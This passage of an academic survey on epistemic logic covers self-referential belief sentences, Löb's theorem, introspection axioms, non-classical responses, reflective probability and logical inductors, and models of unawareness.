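The contradiction is a special case of a theorem about mathematical proof that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a system containing arithmetic can prove "If p is provable, then p" only if it can prove p. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies the theorem to logics of knowledge and belief. For belief, it becomes B(Bp → p) → Bp. Suppose Ruth believes "If I believe that the library is open, then it is open." By Löb's theorem, she then believes that the library is open, even if she has no evidence about it.

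The proof uses another self-referential sentence, r, "If I believe this sentence, then the library is open." Let p be "the library is open".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r ↔ (Br → p) | the meaning of r |
| 2 | Br → B(Br → p) | from 1, by necessitation and K |
| 3 | Br → (BBr → Bp) | from 2, by K |
| 4 | Br → BBr | **axiom 4** |
| 5 | Br → Bp | from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | B(Br → Bp) | from 5, by necessitation |
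| 7 | B(Bp → p) | assumption |
| 8 | B(Br → p) | from 6 and 7, by K |
| 9 | Br | from 1 and 8, by necessitation and K |
| 10 | Bp | from 5 and 9 |

The proof first uses positive introspection at line 4. Line 6 requires Ruth to believe a result that depends on it, so the proof assumes both that she is positively introspective about r and that she believes she is.

If we replace p with a contradiction, r becomes equivalent to s, and the assumption at line 7 becomes Ruth's belief that she does not believe a contradiction. Löb's theorem therefore implies that if she believes her beliefs are consistent, they are not. By the corresponding result for mathematics, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In KD4, Ruth has to believe that her beliefs are consistent, because axiom D is a theorem. In KD45, she must also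 believe Bp → p for every p, because at every world she considers possible she has exactly the beliefs she actually has, and they are all true there. By Löb's theorem, she then believes everything.

Ahrenbach takes the comparison between believers and mathematical systems from Raymond Smullyan's *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986). Smullyan imagined reasoners who believe propositions the way a system proves theorems, and called a reasoner *reflexive* if she can consider sentences like s and r. A *modest* reasoner trusts a belief only where she already has reason to hold it, and has no general confidence that her beliefs are true. Löb's theorem shows that any reflexive reasoner who satisfies K, necessitation and axiom 4 is either modest or inconsistent.

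### Being consistent and believing it

Modesty suggests a way out that does not require Ruth to be inconsistent or unaware of her beliefs. KD4 applies necessitation to its axioms as well as to tautologies, so it requires her to be consistent and positively introspective, and also to believe that she is both. Two models, which differ only in what is accessible from world 3, show that the contradiction depends on this further requirement.

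| World | s | Accessible in the first model | Accessible in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | true | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | false | 2 | none |

At world 1 of both models, Ruth's beliefs are consistent, and whatever she believes, she believes that she believes it. She has no view about s or about whether she believes it. In the first model, she is sure that her beliefs are consistent but leaves open that she is not positively introspective, because at world 3 she believes s without believing that she does. In the second, she is sure that she is positively introspective but leaves open that her beliefs are inconsistent, because at world 3 she believes everything.

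The second model shows what giving up axiom D would involve. Without D, s is equivalent to "My beliefs are consistent." If Ruth believes s, axiom 4 makes her beliefs contradictory, and if they are contradictory, she believes everything, including s. The modal logic of provability gives up D but keeps axiom 4 and Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach objects that a logic of belief without D no longer sets a standard for correct reasoning and merely describes people who sometimes contradict themselves. This seems too strong, because we can still require Ruth to be consistent without requiring her to believe that she is.

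This way out is easier to take if the axioms are norms than if they describe an ideal agent, who would presumably believe that she satisfies them. Hintikka would lose very little by taking it, because his proof that nobody can believe "It is raining but I do not believe it" applies axioms 4 and D to the believer, who needs to believe only tautologies.

A believer who also satisfies negative introspection cannot avoid the contradiction this way. If Ruth does not believe s, she believes that she does not, and so infers s. Either way, then, she believes s. From s she infers that she does not believe it, but by positive introspection she believes that she does. Buridan's sentence is therefore a more serious problem for KD45 than for KD4, since this argument requires Ruth to believe s ↔ ¬Bs but not to believe anything about her own consistency or introspection.

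### Ahrenbach's replacements

Ahrenbach thinks that a logic for people must cover self-referential sentences, because people can reason about them. He says that a logic "crashes" if it yields Löb's theorem for an operator whose accessibility relation is serial or reflexive. KD45 crashes, and so do S4 and S5, the two most common logics of knowledge. S4 and S5 contain the axiom that whatever one knows is true, so in them Löb's theorem implies that everybody knows everything.

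He proposes two logics that combine knowledge and belief. Both have K and necessitation. In both, people know only what is true, believe what they know, and have consistent beliefs. Neither logic contains an introspection axiom. Each has one of the following axioms instead.

| Name | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable Belief | Bp → ¬B¬Kp | Whoever believes p does not believe that she does not know p. |
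| Supported Belief | Bp → ¬K¬Kp | Whoever believes p does not know that she does not know p. |

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle Bp → BKp, which Stalnaker accepts, because it implies positive introspection if people believe whatever they know. He gives a model of the first logic in which Löb's theorem fails, and infers that the second logic, which is weaker, doesn't prove the theorem either.

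But avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough. Reasonable Belief implies negative infallibility. If Ruth believed p and believed that she did not believe it, she would believe she did not know it, which the axiom rules out. So the first logic contains K5c and collapses as K5c does.

The second is also inconsistent, though the proof is slightly longer. If Ruth knew s, then s would be true, so she would not believe it and could not know it. It is therefore a theorem that she does not know s, and by necessitation she knows that she does not know it. By Supported Belief, she does not believe s. So s is true, and since this is a theorem, she knows s, which contradicts the earlier theorem.

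A simpler problem concerns knowledge rather than belief. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) gives a version of a theorem by Richard Montague, which shows that necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true are inconsistent on their own once the language can refer to its own sentences. The proof uses the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If Ruth knew it, it would be true, and so she would not know it. Therefore she does not know it. This proves the sentence, so by necessitation she knows it, which is a contradiction.

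Ahrenbach's models do not show these problems because the models contain no self-referential sentences. In his counterexample to Löb's theorem, one world can access only itself. Ruth would believe s at that world if and only if s were true there, so s could be neither true nor false.

### Belief as a predicate

In the logics discussed so far, B works like "not" in that we attach it to a sentence to form another. We cannot build s from B, the connectives and letters such as p, so we had to add it. The alternative is to treat "believes" as a predicate that applies to names of sentences. Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, prefers this approach because it allows quantification, as in "Some of my beliefs are false" or "Alice knows more about this than I do."

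A language that has a little arithmetic and treats belief as a predicate of sentences also contains s. We can number the sentences and formulas of the language and use the numbers as names. If we apply the formula "Ruth does not believe the result of applying x to its own name" to its own name, the resulting sentence is true exactly when Ruth does not believe that same sentence. This construction, called diagonalisation, works for any predicate the language can express.

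In 1980 Richmond Thomason used it to argue that belief cannot be such a predicate. As Perlis reports the result, Thomason considered someone who believes arithmetic and all logical truths. Her beliefs are closed under modus ponens, she is positively introspective, and for each sentence she believes that if she believes it, it is true. Thomason showed that she believes everything. Bolander gives a short proof, which runs as follows for Ruth.

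1. Ruth believes s ↔ ¬Bs, because it follows from arithmetic.
2. She also believes that if she believes s, then s is true.
3. She infers that she does not believe s, because if she did, s would be true and she would not.
4. From this she infers s, so she believes it.
5. By positive introspection, she believes that she believes s. This contradicts what she inferred in step 3, so she believes everything.

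Ruth already believes a Moore sentence at step 4, before positive introspection is used. She reaches this belief by trusting her own beliefs, which KD45 requires but KD4 does not. Bolander therefore adds a theorem that does not assume this trust. By this theorem, the theory is inconsistent if belief is a predicate and a believer of arithmetic is consistent, closed under modus ponens, and both positively and negatively introspective.

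Many logicians concluded from such results that belief should be an operator rather than a predicate. Perlis disagrees, and shows that modal logics run into the same contradictions once they can refer to sentences and substitute one expression for another. People make such substitutions in ordinary conversation, as in "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have known who you meant." On this view, the operator logics are consistent because they leave out the sentences that cause the contradictions, not because they treat belief better.

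Bolander gives an example of how easily such sentences arise. A robot that stacks blocks should be able to know that it knows nothing about a striped block. But that is itself knowledge about the striped block, so if the robot knows the sentence, the sentence is false. Nobody who wrote the sentence would have intended it to refer to itself, and Bolander remedies the problem by defining "about" more carefully.

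Perlis suspects that the deeper mistake is to describe belief as though it took no time. If someone with exactly two beliefs comes to believe that she has exactly two, she then has three. Similarly, Ruth may have no view about s at noon, notice this, conclude that s is true, and then notice that she now believes it. She changes her mind over time without contradicting herself. But KD4 is a logic of settled beliefs, and if it allows Ruth no settled state of mind about s, her being able to keep changing her mind does not remove the difficulty.

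### Leaving the sentence out

Ordinary KD4 is consistent, because a single world that is accessible from itself satisfies all its axioms. The sentence s can't be formed in its language, so arguments from s don't affect it. This may be all that matters to a theorist who wants to study beliefs about libraries and rain, and beliefs about those beliefs.

Ahrenbach replies that logicians already use self-reference to define common knowledge, since p is common knowledge when p is true and everybody knows that p is common knowledge. But this kind of self-reference is harmless. Caie reports that adding the corresponding notion of common belief to KD4 or KD45 gives a logic that is sound and complete for ordinary models, and therefore consistent. The sentence s is dangerous because it is true only if Ruth does not believe it.

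It is harder to maintain that s is meaningless. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, imagines that the only sentence on the board in room 301 is, in effect, "What the sentence on the board in room 301 expresses is untrue." John wrongly thinks that "2 + 2 = 5" is on the board, so he believes that what the sentence on the board in room 301 expresses is untrue. We have just used the sentence on the board to report his belief, so it must express something he can believe. A sentence can therefore have a meaning even if it happens to refer to itself, and banning expressions like "this sentence" would not eliminate every case of self-reference.

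A defender of positive introspection could instead admit s and exempt it from the axiom. Suppose the two worlds of Caie's model are the same apart from s. Then every sentence that does not involve s has the same truth value at both worlds, and Ruth satisfies both introspection principles for all of these sentences. She fails only where s is involved. The exemption is therefore consistent and narrow, but Perlis would ask for a reason for it. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque made a similar proposal, restricting the predicate version of a logic to match the modal version. Commenting on their proposal, Perlis argues that if an intuitive picture of belief justifies an axiom, it should justify it for every sentence unless the picture itself gives a reason to stop. The normative reading gives such a reason, since nobody who understands s could meet all the norms of KD4 for it.

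### Giving up classical logic

Caie's dissertation describes a believer, Alpha, who can always tell whether she believes s. A rational person, it seems, never believes both a sentence and its negation, and always believes whatever her evidence makes certain. If Alpha does not believe s, she knows this, so her evidence makes s certain and she ought to believe it. If she does believe s, her evidence makes it certain that s is false, so she ought not to believe it. Either way she breaks one of these rules, although she has done nothing wrong beforehand.

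One way to develop a suggestion Earl Conee made in 1987 is to judge Alpha's evidence by what it would support if she had the belief. If she believed s, s would be false, so on this view she has no duty to believe it. Caie answers with a version of the puzzle in which s and "I do not believe s" express the same proposition. When Alpha notices that she does not believe s, she thereby believes it, so this version does not depend on any rule about evidence.

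Sorensen argued that nobody can rationally accept that a sentence is true if and only if she does not believe it. Caie calls this "ostrich rationality", since Alpha can prove the equivalence and would have to ignore the proof. He also doubts that Alpha can reasonably be inconsistent. The preface paradox may show that a reasonable person can have inconsistent beliefs, but not that she can believe both a statement and its negation, because evidence for one is evidence against the other.

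Caie prefers to change the logic. He takes three theories that philosophers have used for the liar sentence and applies each to "Alpha believes s".

| Approach | What it allows about Alpha | Where it stops the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Paracomplete | "She believes s or she does not" may fail | we cannot assume that one of the two cases holds |
| Supervaluationist | She believes s or does not, but it is indeterminate which | a contradiction in each case does not imply a contradiction overall |
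| Paraconsistent | She both believes s and does not | the contradiction does not imply everything |

In the simplest paracomplete model, s and Bs both have a value halfway between true and false. The reasoning in the table at the start of the section then fails at line 4, because we can no longer infer ¬Bs from the fact that Bs leads to a contradiction. Caie proves that in such a model Alpha can satisfy both introspection principles, keep her beliefs consistent and closed under consequence, and believe s ↔ ¬Bs, which is more than any classical solution preserves.

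Caie argues only that anyone who already gives up classical logic because of the liar paradox should give it up here too, since we should describe a believer as rational when we can. The case is weaker for anyone without that prior commitment. The two-world model shows that s is consistent in classical logic, so the contradiction comes from what we demand of Alpha, and it seems drastic to revise logic to keep an ideal of self-knowledge.

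It may also be hard to see what a half-belief of this sort could be. Caie thinks such half-beliefs may be impossible if each belief is a separate mental state, as Páez assumes, but not if a believer has a single state that rules out some possible worlds, as Stalnaker and Lewis suggest. It might then be indeterminate whether that state rules out a given world.

Brouwer objects in *A Paradox of Rejection* that the problem returns. His own puzzle concerns the proposition "I reject this proposition", where rejection is as strong as acceptance but opposed to it. Suppose we solve it by saying it is indeterminate whether Alpha rejects the proposition. He then asks about "I determinately reject this proposition". If her attitude is indeterminate, she does not determinately reject it. Since she is fully aware of her own attitudes, she determinately rejects the claim that she does. But that claim is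 the proposition itself, so she determinately rejects it after all and, being aware of that, also accepts it.

One could reply that it may also be indeterminate whether her attitude is indeterminate. Brouwer answers that it would then be indeterminate whether she is in trouble, whereas the solution was meant to show that she is not. He concludes that nobody can be both fully rational and fully aware of her own attitudes. In his view, even an ideal agent may be irrational about such a proposition, but she is not to blame because she cannot avoid it.

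Brouwer accepts the irrationality, but his argument equally allows us to give up the assumption that Ruth is fully aware of her own beliefs. That seems the smaller loss, since she could remain consistent and know nearly everything about what she believes. If she has degrees of confidence instead of outright beliefs, a very slight uncertainty about what they are may be enough to keep her consistent.

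## A reasoner that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities

Suppose that instead of simply believing or not believing each sentence, Ruth has a probability for it. P(p) = 0.8 means that she is 80% confident that p, and P(p) = 1 means that she is certain of it. The counterpart of positive introspection is that if her probability for p is x, she is certain that it is x:

P(p) = x → P(P(p) = x) = 1

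Suppose a reasoner, Ruth, is always certain of her own probabilities. Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, calls this the triviality axiom, because Ruth's probabilities for ordinary matters like the weather then determine all her probabilities about her own probabilities. Samet proves that the axiom implies negative introspection, although it looks like positive introspection alone. If Ruth's probability for rain is not 0.8, it is some other number, such as 0.6. She is certain that it is 0.6, and therefore that it is not 0.8.

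### Being unsure how confident one is

Exact introspection is a demanding requirement. Ruth may be fairly confident that the library is open but have no idea whether her confidence is 0.71 or 0.72. Williamson's argument about gradual change also seems to apply, since her confidence can change slightly without her noticing. But if Ruth thinks that her probability may be 0.6 or 0.9, it is unclear what makes one of these numbers, or some third number, her actual probability.

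Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey, who both reject exact introspection, hold that Ruth's probability for p is the average of the probabilities she thinks she may have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, her probability is 0.75. Samet proves that this averaging condition is equivalent to *reflection*, the condition that Ruth's probability for p, given that her probability for p is x, should be x.

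Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1986, reprinted in 2016) imposes a similar condition relating a person's probabilities to those of an expert, who may be the same person with more information. Given that the expert's probability for p is x, the person's should be x too. If she defers in this way to all the expert's probabilities together, she must be certain that the expert satisfies exact introspection. This is because, given that the expert has a particular set of probabilities, the person's probability that the expert has that set is 1, so the expert's must be 1 too.

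Samet's models assign probabilities to worlds instead of specifying which worlds are accessible. His main theorem is that someone who satisfies averaging may violate exact introspection, but she must be certain that she satisfies exact introspection.

| World | Library | Ruth's probabilities for the worlds | P(the library is open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | ½ for world 2, ½ for world 3 | 0.5 |
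| 2 | open | 1 for world 2 | 1 |
| 3 | closed | 1 for world 3 | 0 |

At world 1 Ruth's probability is 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. But she is certain that her probability is either 1 or 0, so she wrongly thinks she has made up her mind about the library.

Averaging also gives positive introspection for certainty. If Ruth is certain that the library is open, she gives it probability 1. An average of probabilities can be 1 only if they are all 1, so she is also certain that she is certain. Negative introspection fails at world 1, where she is not certain that the library is open but thinks she may be certain. If "believes that" is read as "is certain that", averaging supports KD4 but not KD45.

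The one-handed clock that Greco discusses casts doubt on averaging, however. Suppose that when the hand points to 53, the viewer gives 52, 53 and 54 a probability of ⅓ each. Her probability that it points to 52 or 54 is then ⅔. If it did point to 52 or 54, this probability would be only ⅓, because only one of her three candidates would be 52 or 54. So given that her probability is ⅔, the hand points to 53, and the claim that it points to 52 or 54 is false. Reflection requires her conditional probability for that claim to be ⅔, but it is 0. If she is responding rationally to what she sees, reflection is not a requirement of rationality. Greco would reply that the case is impossible as described.

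### "My probability for this sentence is below 1"

Let G be the sentence "My probability for G is below 1", and suppose Ruth is certain that G is true if and only if P(G) < 1. Exact introspection then leads to a contradiction, whatever probability she assigns to G.

- If P(G) = 1, she is certain that P(G) = 1. She is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.
- If P(G) is some number x below 1, she is certain that it is x. She is therefore certain that G is true, so P(G) = 1.

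The argument does not require Ruth to believe that she is introspective, just as the KD45 argument about "I do not believe that this sentence is true" does not require the reasoner to believe this of itself.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, test weaker principles. They start from a basic theory of probability for a language that can refer to its own sentences. The theory includes a rule that every theorem has probability 1. They then add one principle at a time as an axiom.

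| Added axiom | Counterpart for belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P(p) = 1 → P(P(p) = 1) = 1 | positive introspection | inconsistent |
| P(p) < 1 → P(P(p) < 1) = 1 | negative introspection | inconsistent |
| P(P(p) < 1) = 1 → P(p) < 1 | negative infallibility | inconsistent |
| P(P(p) = 1) = 1 → P(p) = 1 | BBp → Bp | consistent |
| P(p, given that P(p) = x) = x | none | inconsistent |

Cieśliński and colleagues note that these results fit Williamson's view that our own states are not luminous, though he reached it on other grounds. They add that their proof for positive introspection applies the rule about theorems to a consequence of the new axiom. The proof therefore does not rule out that Ruth is always certain of her certainties, as long as she is not certain that she always is.

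The last row of the table is more surprising, because van Fraassen, who proposed reflection, called this version uncontroversial. Suppose Ruth gives some positive probability to P(G) = x. If x is below 1, then G is true given that P(G) = x, so her conditional probability for G is 1, not x. If x is 1, then G is false given that P(G) = x, so her conditional probability is 0, not 1. Reflection therefore requires her to give probability 0 to every particular value of P(G), including 1. She is then certain that P(G) is not 1, which makes her certain of G, so P(G) = 1. If this is a theorem, she must also be certain that P(G) = 1, which contradicts her certainty that it is not. Without this last step, her beliefs are not contradictory, but they are odd, because she is certain that her probability is below 1 and gives probability 0 to every particular number below 1.

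### Intervals instead of exact numbers

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a principle in 2013 that allows this state of mind. They were working at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety, and wanted a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that an expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) quotes their conclusion that a language can nevertheless contain its own "subjective probability" function. Their principle is that for any fractions a and b,

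if a < P(p) < b, then P(a < P(p) < b) = 1.

If Ruth's probability is 0.8, she is certain that it lies between 0.79 and 0.81, between 0.7999 and 0.8001, and so on, but she need not be certain that it is exactly 0.8.

The principle requires P(G) to be 1. If P(G) were lower, we could choose a fraction b between P(G) and 1. Ruth would then be certain that P(G) < b, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1, a contradiction. When P(G) is 1, the principle makes her certain only that P(G) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. Since she is certain of G, she is also wrongly certain that P(G) is below 1, but her error is smaller than any positive fraction.

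The first-order axioms of arithmetic also have *non-standard* models, which contain extra numbers. Some of these are above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on but still below 1, which is impossible for an ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent assignment satisfying the principle gives all its probability to non-standard models.

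For certainty, G is an exception to positive introspection and even to negative infallibility, since Ruth is certain of G and certain that she is not certain of it. But suppose that she believes whatever has a probability above 0.9. If P(p) > 0.9, she is certain that P(p) > 0.9, so she believes that she believes p. Positive introspection then holds for every sentence, including "I do not believe this sentence." The principle gives that sentence a probability of exactly 0.9, by the same kind of argument as for G. So she does not believe it, but she is only 90% confident that she does not, and negative introspection fails. If belief instead requires a probability of *at least* 0.9, just as certainty requires a probability of at least 1, negative introspection holds for every sentence. Positive introspection then fails, because she believes this sentence without believing that she does.

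Belief defined as confidence above a threshold does not obey KD4, because Ruth can be 92% confident of each of two unrelated sentences but only about 85% confident that both are true.

### Why such probabilities exist

*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* outlines the proof that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the interval principle. The proof considers all assignments that obey the laws of probability and give probability 1 to a background theory such as arithmetic. For each such assignment P, f(P) is the set of these assignments that give probability 1 to the sentence stating that a < P(p) < b whenever this is true. The proof needs a P that belongs to f(P). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the following conditions hold.

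1. The space of assignments is non-empty, compact and convex. Compactness means roughly that it has no missing limit points and does not extend to infinity. Convexity means that a weighted average of two assignments is also in the space.
2. f(P) is never empty. If we let the language's probability symbol stand for P, all the interval facts about P come out true, so some assignment is certain of them.
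3. f(P) is convex, because an average of two assignments that are certain of the same facts is also certain of them.
4. f has a *closed graph*. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … approach P, that each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and that Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q. Then Q belongs to f(P). If P(p) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(p) once n is large enough. From then on every Qₙ is certain of this, and so is Q.

Exact introspection fails the fourth condition, as G shows. If P(G) is below 1, every assignment in f(P) gives G probability 1. If P(G) is 1, exact introspection requires every assignment in f(P) to give G probability 0. The required probability of G jumps from 1 to 0 when P(G) reaches 1, so no assignment belongs to its own set. When P(G) is 1, the interval principle instead allows G any probability from 0 to 1, including 1.

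Although the principle is true of Ruth, she cannot be certain that it is. If she were, she could follow the argument that P(G) = 1 and become certain that G is false. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows something stronger. Ruth can be certain that her probabilities are coherent, but she must give probability 0 to their being coherent and also satisfying the principle. If both were true, P(G) would be 1 and G would be false, and she gives probability 0 to G being false.

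*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* applies introspection only when a statement about Ruth's probability is true. Some self-referential sentences then get a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The 2013 approach gives every sentence a definite probability but makes Ruth slightly unsure what that probability is.

### A margin that blocks Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem for belief used positive introspection, and the proof fails with even a tiny margin of error. Suppose Ruth is certain that the library is open if her probability for "The library is open" is at least 0.8. Let L be "If my probability for L is at least 0.9, the library is open."

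Suppose that P(L) is at least 0.95. If Ruth's introspection has a small margin for error, she is certain that P(L) is at least 0.9. Combining this with L, she is at least 95% confident that the library is open, so by the first assumption it is open. If she can follow this reasoning, she becomes certain that if P(L) is at least 0.95, the library is open. To establish L, she needs the same result with 0.9 in place of 0.95. She can get it for 0.91 or 0.9001, but not for 0.9 itself as long as introspection needs some margin. With exact introspection, she could get it for 0.9 and complete the proof.

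This blocks one proof of Löb's theorem, but there is also a counterexample to the theorem itself. If Ruth is certain that her probabilities are coherent, she is certain that she gives every contradiction probability 0. She is therefore certain that if her probability for a contradiction is at least 0.8, the contradiction is true, because she is certain that the "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem held for her, she would be certain of the contradiction, but she is not. So she can trust her probabilities to this extent and remain consistent, whereas a believer in KD4 who trusted her own beliefs in this way would become inconsistent.

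Without Löb's theorem, the probabilities of some sentences remain unsettled. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) looked for a probabilistic version of the theorem to analyse sentences like "This sentence is probably true." If "probably" means "with a probability of at least 0.9", the interval principle allows the sentence only a probability of 0, 0.9 or 1, but does not determine which.

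### Logical inductors

The fixed-point proof does not give a way to compute Ruth's probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as more theorems become available. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A sequence of such prices is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

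Their introspection theorem concerns a series of sentences, one for each day, that a computer can generate efficiently. Let φₙ be the sentence for day n, for example "The nth digit of π is a 7", and take a range such as 5% to 15%. For any efficiently computable series of positive margins δₙ that shrinks to zero, there is a series of errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

- if the probability of φₙ on day n is inside the range by more than δₙ, the inductor's probability that it is in the range is above 1 − εₙ;
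- if it is outside the range by more than δₙ, the inductor's probability that it is in the range is below εₙ.

The theorem guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day, because the inductor may not yet have learned how the sentence relates to its own prices. It also doesn't establish how quickly the errors shrink. An inductor only approaches certainty over a series of sentences, so it falls short of the interval principle, which requires complete certainty about every sentence at once. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove an approximate version of averaging, in which the difference between the probability of φₙ and the inductor's expected value for that probability approaches zero as n grows.

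Inductors handle self-reference in much the same way as the interval principle. Take a series of sentences of the form "The inductor's probability for this sentence on day n is below 80%". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, they would sell. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will fall on. The theorem covers only percentages strictly between 0 and 100, so it does not apply to G. But the same reasoning suggests that the price of G would approach a dollar, since traders would profit by buying it whenever it was clearly lower.

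Garrabrant and colleagues credit Hintikka with the KK principle but doubt that it is always desirable, because a reasoner may know some things only implicitly and it is unclear how many layers of "she knows that she knows" to require. Their theorem doesn't require settling these questions. Sentences about the inductor's probabilities can form an efficiently computable series, so the result extends to probabilities about those probabilities, and to any fixed number of further layers. But each layer may take longer to learn, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inductor will have learned any of them by a given day.

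## Three claims that only negative introspection makes contradictory

Someone who accepts positive introspection still has to decide whether to accept negative introspection, ¬Bp → B¬Bp. Adding this axiom to Hintikka's KD4 gives KD45, the usual textbook logic. KD4 allows all of the following claims about Ruth, where p is "the library is open", but each is a contradiction in KD45.

| Claim | Formula | Why it is a contradiction in KD45 |
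|---|---|---|
| She thinks she believes p, but she does not. | BBp ∧ ¬Bp | By axiom 5 she believes that she does not believe p. She also believes that she does, and axiom D forbids believing both. |
| She does not believe p and has not noticed. | ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬Bp | This is the negation of axiom 5. |
| She allows that she may believe p falsely. | ¬B(Bp → p) | If she believes p, she also believes "If I believe p, then p", because p implies it. If she does not believe p, by axiom 5 she believes that she does not, which implies the same conditional. |

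None of these arguments uses positive introspection, so the claims are contradictions in KD5 too. In KD4 they are all true in a single model, the one of Ruth at minute 42 of her wait for the bus, with the library in place of the buses and the worlds numbered from 0.

| World | Library | Accessible | Bp | Bp → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | 1 and 2 | false | true |
| 1 | closed | 2 | true | false |
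| 2 | open | 2 | true | true |

As at the bus stop, Ruth wrongly thinks at world 0 that she believes p, so she has not noticed that she doesn't believe it. At world 1 she believes the library is open when it is closed, so at world 0 she thinks she may be making this mistake.

The three claims differ in strength. If Ruth wrongly thinks she believes p, she must allow that she may believe it falsely. Otherwise she would believe both "I believe p" and "If I believe p, then p", and so would believe p after all. If she allows that she may believe p falsely, she considers possible a world where she believes p and p is false. So she does not believe p, and she does not believe that she lacks the belief.

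Two changes to the model show that the converse implications fail. If world 0 can access itself, then at world 0 Ruth no longer thinks she believes p, but the other two claims remain true. If world 1 can access itself as well, she has no false belief at any world, and the only claim still true at world 0 is that she lacks the belief and has not noticed. Both changes keep accessibility serial and transitive. A logician who wants to rule out one of these claims can therefore often do so by adding something weaker than axiom 5 to KD4.

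### Thinking that one has a belief

To show that KD4 does not contain BBp → Bp, Rieger uses a model whose worlds are the natural numbers, each of which can access all the larger ones. He makes p true at world 1 and false from world 2 onwards, but these values should be reversed. As printed, Ruth does not believe p at any world, so BBp is false at world 0. If p is instead false at world 1 and true from world 2 onwards, she believes p at every world except world 0, so BBp is true and Bp is false at world 0. Merging the worlds from 2 onwards into one world that can access itself gives the three-world model above.

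Even KD4 limits this mistake. If Ruth thinks she believes that the library is open, she cannot also believe that it is closed. By positive introspection she would believe that she believes it is closed. Since she believes that her beliefs are consistent, she would conclude that she does not believe it is open, which contradicts what she thinks she believes. So KD4 allows a case like Juliet's, who thinks she believes in racial equality, if her biased conduct leaves her without a view, but not if it amounts to believing the opposite.

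Baumann thinks nobody can make the mistake. A defender of KD4 who agrees with him can add BBp → Bp as an axiom and still allow Ruth to lack beliefs without noticing. The mistake therefore gives little support to KD45, whether or not people make it.

### Not having noticed

A man orders a house, and it never occurs to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway he has planned. The economist Oliver Hart gave this as an example of something he had failed to foresee. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) find it natural to say that such a man does not know that the regulations forbid his driveway, but absurd to say that he knows he does not know it. Economists call his condition *unawareness*, and it matters to them because people cannot write contracts that provide for events they do not foresee.

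*Awareness and partitional information structures* (Rustichini and Modica 1994) contrasts unawareness with uncertainty. A person is uncertain about something if she does not know it but knows that she doesn't. She is unaware of it if she does not know it, does not know that she does not know it, and so on without end. The paper adds a symmetry axiom, that a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of its negation. For example, someone who has never thought of rain has never thought of the absence of rain either.

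*Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini 1999) defines being aware of p as knowing p or knowing that one does not know it. Under this definition, negative introspection for knowledge means that everybody is aware of everything. Modica and Rustichini had proved in 1994 that adding the symmetry axiom to S4, a logic of knowledge, yields negative introspection, so nobody in the resulting logic is unaware of anything.

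An example from Dekel and colleagues shows how symmetry fails in S4. Sherlock Holmes and Watson are in a house with a dog and a cat. The dog would bark at a man, and the cat would howl at a strange dog. Holmes and Watson hear nothing. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson does not see that the silence means anything.

| What happened | What they hear | What Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
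| a man broke in | barking | a man broke in |
| a dog got in | howling | a dog got in |
| nobody came | nothing | all three |

On the silent night Watson does not know that there was an intruder. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because he considers it possible that a man broke in, and in that case he would know. So by the 1999 definition he is unaware of "There was an intruder". But he is aware of "There was no intruder", because he would not know this in any of the three cases and so knows that he does not know it.

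Modica and Rustichini leave open how awareness should work for belief, which can be false. Their result about symmetry does not carry over from S4 to KD4. Samet's three-world model is a counterexample if belief is taken to be certainty. In it, Ruth wrongly thinks she has made up her mind about whether the library is open. She believes neither that it is open nor that it is closed, and she does not believe that she lacks either belief. Symmetry and axioms D and 4 hold for every sentence in this model, but axiom 5 fails. Yet it would be odd to call Ruth unaware of a question she thinks she has answered.

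So someone can lack a belief, and not believe that they lack it, yet still be aware of the matter. Dekel and colleagues treat this combination only as a necessary condition for unawareness, and they state three requirements.

1. If a person is unaware of something, she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it.
2. Nobody knows, of a particular thing, that she is unaware of it. She may know that there are things she has not thought of, but not which ones.
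3. If a person is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

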